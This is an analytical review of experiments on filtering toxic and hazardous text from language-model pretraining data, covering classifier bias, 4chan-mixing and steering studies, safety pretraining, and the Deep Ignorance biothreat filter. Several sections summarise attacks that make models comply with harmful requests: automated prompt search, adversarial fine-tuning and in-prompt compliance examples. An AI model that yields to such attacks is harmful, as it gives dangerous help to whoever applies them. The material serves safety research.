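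This is to be expected, because a classifier's precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. A developer who kept filtering to lower the automatic toxicity score further would mainly teach the model to avoid text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic.

The toxicity classifier often misjudges text containing the word "gay". The word appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained at the strictest threshold. One member of the team read 50 of the continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

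### Loss on text about and by minorities

A model trained on filtered text may also handle the subjects and dialects that the filter removed worse than before. Welbl and colleagues tested this by measuring loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They first used Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four ethnic groups in the United States. The model trained on unfiltered text had almost the same loss on sentences about men (3.412) and women (3.414). Filtering raised both losses, but more for women.

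Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups before filtering and the largest increase in loss after it. The filter therefore created a new disadvantage, since the original model had predicted text about this group better than text about European Americans.

Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 respectively. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same effect for several techniques that make models less toxic. Stronger techniques made predictions for African American English and for tweets mentioning minorities fall further behind those for White-aligned English.

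Large differences in loss are good evidence of bias, but small ones don't rule it out. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter on a model's output. If the filter lets through only one in 100 million texts about actresses, the probability of such a text falls by a factor of at most 100 million, which adds at most ln(100,000,000), or about 18.4, to its total loss. Researchers usually report loss per token, and in a text of 500 tokens the increase is less than 0.04 per token. In general, if the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token of a text of n tokens rises by at most ln(1/ε)/n. A model that almost never writes about actresses could therefore look nearly unbiased. Welbl and colleagues warn that filtering the training data can hide a bias in a similar way.

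### Why filters remove quotations and keep polite contempt

Whether a sentence is abusive depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, and it is often impossible to tell this from the sentence alone. The examples below use an imaginary list whose only entries are "idiot" and "idiots".

| Text | Use of the word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The witness said that the driver had called her an idiot. | Quotation in a news report | Removed |
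| "You idiot," she laughed, and hugged him. | Fiction | Removed |
| Please don't call new players idiots. We all had to learn. | Counter-speech, which opposes abuse | Removed |
| Welcome to Kitchen Idiots, the club for hopeless cooks! | Insult that a group has reclaimed for itself | Removed |
| How nice that someone from your village can use a fork. | None, but the remark is contemptuous | Kept |

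A longer list would not help with the last example, because every word in it is harmless. Adding "village" or "fork" would remove travel writing and recipes.

Classifiers make similar mistakes, partly because they pick up accidental patterns in their training examples. Welbl and colleagues cite earlier research that traces some of these errors to how often identity terms appear in toxic examples. If many of the comments that mention gay people are insults, the classifier learns to associate the word "gay" with toxicity, and then gives a high toxicity score to a wedding announcement that contains it. Something similar happens with dialect. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English.

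Another test by Welbl and colleagues suggests that at least some of the difference is error, rather than a result of those tweets being ruder. They had the unfiltered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated the continuations of tweets in African American English as more toxic, while human raters found almost no difference (average scores of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). The raters scored only 100 continuations for each dialect, so they could have missed a small real difference.

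Classifiers for toxic language also tend to learn from online comments. Court reports and novels differ from comments in style and purpose, and insults in them usually serve a different function, so a classifier can wrongly flag these texts as toxic. It can also miss polite contempt, which resembles ordinary friendly comments. If the remark about the fork gets the same score as a sincere compliment, no threshold can remove the remark without also removing the compliment.

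Better training examples would help with some of this, but people don't always agree on the right label. Welbl and colleagues found that their own instructions left raters unsure about many cases, such as texts that quoted abuse to disagree with it, reported neutrally on a war, used satire, or were rude about Nazis. A reclaimed slur was hard to rate without knowing who had written it. A developer has to decide what to do with such texts before a classifier can learn to recognise them.

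### Differences between filters

Filters disagree, as one would expect given how difficult these judgements are. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and identified eight approaches to harmful text. Most developers had not released enough for others to reproduce their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl text that mentioned people whose gender and origin they could look up in a public database.

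In a direct comparison of three classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged nearly all of Perspective's sentences, but only 35.8% of those flagged by Dolma's classifier. More than half of the sentences profanity-check flagged were ones that Dolma's classifier did not flag. Different thresholds may explain some of this. Even so, two developers who both say they removed toxic text with a classifier may have removed largely different sentences.

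Word lists differ even more in what they target. The C4 list mostly matched sexual words. A list of hateful terms from the HateBase database mostly matched words related to race and sexuality, but its five most frequent matches also included "married to". A filter with that entry would delete sentences from many ordinary biographies.

Nearly all the filters for harmful text removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, and Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Perspective removed so few sentences that the difference was negligible. Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering. A developer may want to remove such text, so not all of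 the gap is error, but the filtering still leaves the corpus with a smaller share of text about women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a chosen collection of good text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Both therefore raised the share of harmful text, the second by about a quarter.

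In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 list, the HateBase list, Dolma's classifier and the HateBERT classifier on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. In one case, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

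The 88.5% is not an error rate for a whole corpus, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and these are harder to judge than average. The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could keep a sentence that they found offensive. The two students gave the same answer in 85% of cases, but much of that agreement could be chance, because both wanted to keep most sentences.

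Among sentences that at least one of the four filters in the audit flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages don't measure how much of all text about either group the list would remove.

Stranisci and colleagues looked for missed harmful text by running three guardrail models on 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. Guardrail models check what users type into a chatbot and what it answers. One of the three, MD-Judge, labelled 2,948 of the sentences (about 1.1%) as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people. Many of these may not be real misses, because the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged.

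The students wanted to remove some text that had passed every filter, such as an advertisement that described sex workers as objects for the reader's pleasure. A less clear case was a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners to gain voters. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe. The audit lists it as a sentence to keep because one student thought removing it would mean losing a political point of view.

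## Three experiments that trained models on more or less toxic text

The DeepMind experiments on C4 showed that a model trained on strictly filtered text writes less toxic text but also predicts ordinary text less well. They did not establish whether such a model gets worse at recognising abuse, or how it responds to post-training, when developers adjust a pretrained model's behaviour. Three other experiments examined these questions using models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In all three, models trained on filtered text could still produce a good deal of the kinds of text the filters target.

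### Less toxic output, slightly worse detection

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of preparing a corpus. When they published the results in 2023, they knew of no larger public study of this kind. For each of five Perspective toxicity thresholds, they removed every document that scored above it and trained a model on the rest. They trained another model on text filtered with C4's word list. They trained one more after removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic text.

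They measured toxic output with the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected, and with prompts about gender, race and religion designed to draw out biased text. To measure how well each model detected offensive or hateful text, they trained it further on labelled examples, then tested it on new ones. Two of the four test sets came from DynaHate, whose adversarial examples are meant to mislead a classifier. They also tested the models on about 30 question-answering datasets.

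The table shows the results for C4. The third column gives the percentage of toxic openings that the model continued with toxic text. The last three columns give the average change compared with the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic openings continued with toxic text | Toxic output | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 87.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
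| None | 100% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 84.3% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | 81.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | 71.3% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | 65.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | 55.0% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 74.7% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

Even with 39% of the text gone, the model wrote something toxic after 55% of the toxic openings and 20% of the harmless ones. (The counting rule is probably the same as in the DeepMind experiments, where one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough.)

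Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off between writing less toxic text and recognising it. The table supports this, but the two effects differ greatly in size. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by 35% and detection by only 1.8%. Detection dropped sharply only at 0.3, and mostly on the adversarial examples. The score on one DynaHate set fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, fell from 91.1 to 90.2. Perhaps a model can learn to recognise typical abuse from the remaining text and the labelled examples, but not abuse designed to escape notice.

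The researchers trained only one model per filter, and chance can shift such results by a few points. On the Pile, for instance, the model trained at a threshold of 0.9 continued 80.4% of the toxic openings with toxic text, while the models trained at the stricter thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 both did so for 83.3%. The small losses in detection are probably still real, because detection got worse at every step on both corpora.

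Filtering also reduced toxic output less on the Pile than on C4. The strictest threshold removed 40% of the text, about as much as on C4, but the share of toxic openings that the model continued with toxic text fell only from 88.9% to 78.5%.

The losses in question answering are harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 54% of C4 improved question answering by 0.7%, and removing the least toxic 8% improved it by 1.7%. Some of the text with high toxicity scores was probably useful, which fits their finding that such documents tend to be long and well written.

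They also tried leaving out whole sources. Leaving out books, which are about 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic output by 6% and detection of toxic text by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which is 2% of the Pile and contains little toxic language, raised toxic output by about 4%. If that isn't chance, a model's toxicity also depends on how much neutral text it learns from.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxic text, and rely on later methods to limit toxic output. This is reasonable only if those methods work well on a model trained on more toxic text, which the researchers did not test.

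### Adding 4chan posts to C4

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. (This is a different Li from the one who led the work on WMDP.) They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They treated the 4chan posts as almost completely toxic and C4 as almost completely clean.

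The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant and added enough posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. This avoids a problem in the earlier experiment, where stricter filters also left less text. The corpora ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each corpus, from different random starting points.

The 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, the model trained on C4 alone scored 31.2% and the one with 20% 4chan text scored 32.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the forum adds linguistic variety, but a gain of 1.6 points is weak evidence of an improvement when both scores are so close to guessing. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. Detection of toxic text improved as the share of 4chan text rose, as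 Longpre and colleagues also found.

The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al.), and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The model trained on C4 alone scored 41.40 on ToxiGen and 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.50 and 46.08.

The filters behind C4 had therefore removed only a small part of what a model needs to write toxic text. Adding roughly two billion tokens from a notorious web forum raised the ToxiGen score by only a fifth and the other score by about half. A model that has learned to continue text in the same tone can continue a hateful statement in a hateful tone, and it needs few rude words to do so. The ToxiGen score of 41.40 may be somewhat inflated, because ToxiGen's toxic prompts are about 13 minority groups and Perspective tends to overrate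 the toxicity of text that mentions minorities.

### Steering the models away from toxic text

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic with activation steering. As a language model processes text, each part of the network computes numbers called activations. If a developer finds a pattern in the activations that accompanies toxic text, they can shift the activations in the opposite direction while the model is writing, without changing the model's parameters.

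The method has three steps. First, the developer records the activations of each attention head on many toxic and harmless texts, and trains a separate simple classifier for each head, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. An attention head is a small component of the network that relates words in a text to one another, and Olmo-1B has 384 of them. Second, the developer selects the heads whose probes are most accurate, in this case 30. Third, whenever the model generates a word, the developer shifts the activations of those heads in the harmless direction. Li and colleagues tried weak, medium and strong shifts.

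They compared this with a prompt telling the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. The table shows results for both, along with each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the adjustment does more damage.

| Training text | Adjustment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
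| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

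The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic when both were weakly steered. Weak steering raised each model's loss by only 0.03. The prompt also worked better on the 4chan model.

The 4chan model's advantage shrinks at higher steering strengths if one compares versions with similar damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two models perform about the same. The 4chan model with medium steering scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering scores 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. On ToxiGen, the 4chan version is still much less toxic, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. However, Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, so if they used the same probes for steering, they had probably fitted the steering to that test.

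They also applied two common post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked only slightly better with 4chan text in the corpus: the clean model scored 39.27 on ToxiGen afterwards, and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 37.62. The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 4chan model scored 27.45 and 13.02. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73. This is arguably better evidence than the steering results, because the improvement barely changed the loss and did not depend on choosing the right heads.

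### The explanation by entanglement

Li and colleagues explain these results by how a network stores concepts. Many researchers think a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. A network has to represent more features than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to that of an unrelated feature, and pushing the model away from toxicity would also disturb that feature.

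They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of feature i, as a vector of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

The researchers trained a tiny network with four-dimensional activations on artificial sequences to see how entanglement depends on the training data. The data contained 12 features, three times the number of dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which here is √(8/44), or about 0.43. In practice, typical features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features with too few examples were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that of the others as the researchers added examples.

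It's less clear that this happens in Olmo-1B. There, Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of linear probes in the model trained on C4 alone and in the one trained with 25% 4chan text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the second model, and probes on more of its attention heads had very high accuracy. This shows that toxic and harmless texts were easier to separate, but not that the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features, because a probe can be accurate even if its direction is also used for something else.

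The losses in the steering table don't fit the explanation very well either. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28, but if toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should do less damage there. An increase of 0.61 means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, a little over half the probability it did before. Perhaps the same setting moves the activations further in the 4chan model, which would explain both the larger benefit and the greater damage.

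### Limits of the 4chan result

The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Above that, they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. With DPO, the best results came at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues say that 25% is far too much for practical use, and that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

The experiment also doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. A corpus with 10% 4chan text has much more abuse than the raw crawl, where Mendu and colleagues found few pages that promoted hate or violence. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding toxic text on purpose. A developer who turned off C4's word list would mostly get back other kinds of text.

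Using a single forum may also have helped. Posts from one board share a vocabulary and style, so a model may learn this concentrated toxic text as one distinct kind of writing, which would be fairly easy to steer away from. Insults scattered through novels, news reports and comment sections might not produce such a clear direction.

Li and colleagues also tested the models against an automated attack that searches for prompts that elicit harmful text. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and on 82% with the 4chan model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two steered models is only 15 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model considerably, so some attacks may have failed only because the model wrote less coherent text.

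### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A developer can also expose a model to harmful subjects without using the original text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm and replaced the harmful ones with rewritten versions. Their definition of harm is much wider than toxic language and includes fraud, malware, self-harm and disinformation.

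The researchers started with pages from FineWeb that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 (safe) to 5, then used those scores to choose and train cheaper classifiers. One candidate, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, often gave harmless pages a 4 or 5. It gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 because of "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The researchers instead combined two other classifiers and gave each page the higher score, which favours recall over precision.

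A language model rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3, adding an explanation of why the content was sensitive or misleading. The new versions included lectures, podcasts and conversations. One web page with a photograph of a lynching, a caption and some forum menus became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

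They considered pages scored 4 or 5 too harmful for this, so they turned them into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as short educational articles, which they call moral education data.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of these texts, then trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models then rarely complied with such requests, whatever their pretraining data. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on school mathematics problems. Earlier research had found that even harmless training of this kind can undo a model's tendency to refuse.

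The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training. The last column gives the average accuracy on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
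| With refusals also added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. With all the added texts, the model complied with such requests less than half as often as the filtered model did. The rate fell further, to about 8%, when Maini and colleagues also labeled unsafe passages in the training text and used the label to guide the model's output.

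They say the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% happened because the model had never encountered unsafe content and so never learned to respond to it. That is plausible, but the filter also removed pages that discuss harm sensibly. A page that warns about a type of fraud may get a score of 1 or 2, and losing many such pages could make a model worse at recognising fraud, even if exposure to real scams would teach it nothing useful. The five-point difference between the two models is also not very large.

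The later improvements don't show that a model benefits from toxic text, because none of the added texts was meant to be toxic. The rewritten pages cover harmful subjects in a careful tone, and the dialogues teach refusal directly. Li and colleagues instead added abusive text from 4chan. Both papers argue against simply removing harmful text, but only the 4chan experiment supports leaving some of it unchanged.

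The comparison doesn't include unfiltered text with all the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education added. Without that combination, one can't tell whether removing the original pages helped or whether the added texts would have worked just as well alongside them.

Maini and colleagues' results show a small loss of factual knowledge from training only on safe pages, although they warn that the loss can be large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 35.2% and the one trained only on safe pages scored 34.6%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the score to 33.0%, perhaps because the language model left out details when it rewrote them.

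### A retest of the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues later used stronger attacks to test two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, a baseline and one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They tried several ways to make the models comply with harmful requests, including training them further on examples of compliance and putting such examples in the prompt.

The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt through further training, and with the same safeguards added to both, it was not consistently more robust than the baseline. With examples in the prompt, the filtered models were on average much easier to manipulate. Some post-training safeguards helped considerably more than the filter did. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that these results would hold for much larger models.

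This agrees with the finding that filtering alone doesn't make a model refuse more reliably. It is weaker evidence about the full recipe, since by their description the second model differed from the baseline in its filtering. The attacks were also more severe than training on mathematics problems. A model that still refuses after harmless training may stop refusing when somebody deliberately trains it to comply.

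The result fits what O'Brien and colleagues suspect, that filtering does little against tendencies that don't depend on precise facts. A model that can follow instructions and has some general knowledge can try to answer a harmful request even if its training text contained no similar request.

### Do models need exposure to toxic text?

The argument for training on toxic text is that a model must be able to recognise toxicity to avoid it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that post-training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They argue that if developers can't remove this ability, it is better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that later methods can find and suppress it.

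*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives another reason. A model trained without toxic passages has still seen nearly all of their words in other contexts. To recognise abuse, it has to tell abusive uses of familiar words from other uses, with few examples of the abusive ones. The task is simpler for a technical field such as medicine, because the model can learn to refuse whenever the material is unfamiliar.

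But models can get this exposure after pretraining instead. Longpre and colleagues trained every model on labelled examples of abuse before testing detection. The models pretrained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5 or higher then came within about 2% of the unfiltered one on average. A developer who wants a model to recognise abuse could therefore filter moderately and later supply labelled examples, which, unlike forum posts, are marked as abusive or not. Results on the adversarial test sets suggest that this works less well after very strict filtering.

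It also isn't clear that any of these language models was trained without toxic text, because the filters left some behind. The experiments compare smaller and larger amounts of it, so they can't show what a model would do without any.

An experiment with image generators came closer to this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared models trained on different shares of unsafe images, and even those trained on none produced some unsafe output. Their rate was still 9.6% with a text encoder (the part that interprets the prompt) designed to be safer, and 23.1% when the training images were real photographs instead of synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to combine elements of harmless images into unsafe ones. Language models can probably do something similar, since insults are made of ordinary words and grammar. But images are too different from text for the percentages to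 apply to language models.

Reducing a model's exposure to toxic text can still make its output much less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which training tokens make a model toxic and suppresses their effect during training. It lowered toxicity by a factor of up to 10 compared with ordinary training, and up to 3 compared with methods such as DPO. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more toxic text leads to better models, although the DPO models in that comparison were not trained on a corpus with added 4chan posts.

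Whether exposure is worth the risk also depends on who controls the finished model. The 4chan model is less toxic only while somebody steers it or after further training has changed its behaviour. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep the steering on. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without steering and get the version that scored 49.50 on ToxiGen. Filtering doesn't have this weakness, but its benefits can fade too. In *No Safe Dose*, further training after pretraining removed part of the safety that the image models had gained from filtered data.

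The experiments were small, so their results are difficult to apply to current models. Papers from 2026 have taken up related questions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), for example, studies how early in pretraining to introduce safety material. The 4chan experiment doesn't settle whether toxic text must make up a certain share of a model's corpus or only reach a certain total. Its best mixture had about two billion tokens of 4chan posts. A corpus of three trillion tokens, the size of Dolma, would contain more toxic text than that if only 0.1% of its tokens were toxic. If the total matters, a large model trained on filtered web text may already have seen enough. If the share matters, reproducing the 10% mixture in a corpus that size would require adding hundreds of billions of tokens of abuse, which developers probably wouldn't want to do and couldn't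 find enough text for.

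## Deep Ignorance, an experiment in removing biothreat material

Models trained on text filtered for toxic language could still produce a lot of toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues got a clearer result when they filtered for biothreat proxy knowledge. On one form of the WMDP-Bio test, most of their filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They also published enough detail to estimate how much harmless text they removed and to judge how far to trust the test scores.

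Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published Deep Ignorance in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It appeared that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers were mainly interested in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A little further training can often undo such a model's post-training. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model something it had never learned would be harder than training it to stop refusing.

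### Building the blocklist and the classifier

The filter starts from the labelled papers that came with WMDP-Bio. The researchers gave 15,231 of the papers with proxy knowledge to Meta's Llama 3.3 and had it list scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. Llama then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in proxy papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

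The 40% rule is fairly loose, because a term can stay on the list even if most of the papers that use it are about general biology. About 27% of the papers in the two labelled biology collections contain proxy knowledge, so a term equally common in both would already reach about 27%. A published sample of 100 terms includes many virus names, but also routine laboratory supplies and parts of the immune system.

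The simplest version of the filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms. The other versions deleted such a document only if a classifier also scored it above a threshold. The researchers made the classifier by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 examples.

Of these examples, 67,517 counted as proxy knowledge: 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewritten versions of papers, and 6,485 web documents that Llama had labelled. The researchers told Llama to label borderline text as unwanted and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19, so the classifier learned a broad definition of proxy knowledge.

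Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About 70% of the filter's computation went into preparing the examples and training the classifier, which a developer has to do only once, however large the corpus. The 0.83% doesn't include the work of producing the labelled papers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the benchmark's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. A developer filtering for another subject may have to pay for similar material.

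The blocklist saves only a modest amount of computation. Running the classifier on every web document would have taken about twelve times as much computation as running it on the flagged ones, or roughly 2.6% of the amount used in training. The true figure is probably lower, since longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. A developer could feasibly classify every document, and would then not depend on the blocklist to find the relevant ones.

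### How many documents each filter removed

The number of documents removed depended heavily on whether the researchers used the classifier and where they set its threshold. They used a strict threshold of 0.0105, chosen to remove about 5% of the annealing mixture, and a lenient one of 0.5.

| Filter | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
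| Blocklist, then strict classifier | – | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then lenient classifier | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

The blocklist alone removed nine times as many web documents as the blocklist with the lenient classifier. Llama's labels allow a rough estimate of the prevalence of proxy knowledge, which neither figure measures. Llama labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and classed about 11% as proxy knowledge. If those documents were typical, about 11% of the 34.5 million flagged documents were proxy knowledge, which is a little under 1% of the web corpus. This is close to the 0.94% that the lenient classifier removed, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the classifier was trained on Llama's labels.

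By this estimate, most of what the blocklist removed from the web corpus was not the material it was meant to remove. The estimate omits relevant documents with fewer than two listed terms, and it includes borderline cases because Llama was instructed to count them.

Scientific papers contain proxy knowledge more often than web pages do. If the lenient classifier removed 0.94% of the web pages in the annealing mixture, as it did in the main web corpus, about 1.6 million of the 1.8 million documents it removed from the mixture came from other sources. Nearly all of those were probably papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific literature. That would be about 5% of the papers in the mixture, or five times the rate for web pages. But the main web corpus is so large that the classifier removed more than twice as many documents from it, so a developer can't remove most proxy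 knowledge by dropping one collection of papers, even though that knowledge is concentrated by subject.

### What the recall and precision figures measure

The blocklist's recall of 98% comes from two test sets and may not hold for the corpus.

One test set consisted of labelled papers, rewritten papers and harmless texts on other subjects. The blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection, so, unsurprisingly, nearly all the other proxy papers contained at least two of them. A larger test set added 7,664 web documents that Llama had labelled, but the researchers had chosen only documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist's recall on these was necessarily 100%.

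The reported precision figures confirm this, since they imply that the blocklist wrongly flagged about 6,860 documents in the smaller test set and about 13,500 in the larger one. The difference almost equals the number of harmless web documents the researchers had added, so the blocklist flagged every one of them. Llama had classed 1,027 of the 7,664 web documents as proxy knowledge, which gives a precision of about 13% on web text. The published figures of 58% and 44% are higher because proxy papers and their rewritten versions make up a large share of both test sets.

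Nobody knows how many relevant documents were among the 375 million that the blocklist didn't flag. If one in a thousand contained proxy knowledge, the filter would have missed about 375,000 documents, and its recall would still be around 90%. If one in a hundred did, it would have missed about as many as it caught. The blocklist could easily miss a short forum answer that states a relevant fact but uses only one listed term.

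Running the classifier on a random 1% of the unflagged documents would have given a first estimate and used about 0.02% of the training computation. Because all the classifier's web examples came from flagged documents, it could make more mistakes on unflagged ones. Someone would therefore also have to read a sample.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well their filters performed on the actual corpus, because labelling enough documents would be difficult. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models' scores fell close to chance. This is a reasonable argument for their own models, which were fairly small and learned little that the test could detect from the documents the filter missed. A larger model trained for longer might learn more from those same documents.

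### Harmless documents among those removed

The researchers also published twelve documents that the blocklist and strict classifier had removed from the annealing mixture. They picked two at random from each of six sources. Four had nothing to do with biology:

- a business report on oil prices during the pandemic
- an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of COVID-19
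- a programmer's question about protecting compiled software from copying
- a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring

The other eight were about medicine or biology, including a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia article about combining antibiotics. Some of these may count as proxy knowledge by Llama's broad standard, but none looks like something most people would want to keep out of a language model.

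Some of these errors are easy to explain. A report that mentions the pandemic can contain listed terms without technical content, and Llama's instructions encouraged it to be strict about COVID-19. The French exercise was probably unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on English. The software question is harder to explain. The researchers say most of what the filter removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was probably harmless.

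Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate. They are also unrepresentative, because each source supplied two regardless of how much the filter had removed from it, while most removed documents came from Semantic Scholar and the web. The blocklist alone was presumably less precise, since these documents had also gone through the classifier, which was meant to reduce false alarms.

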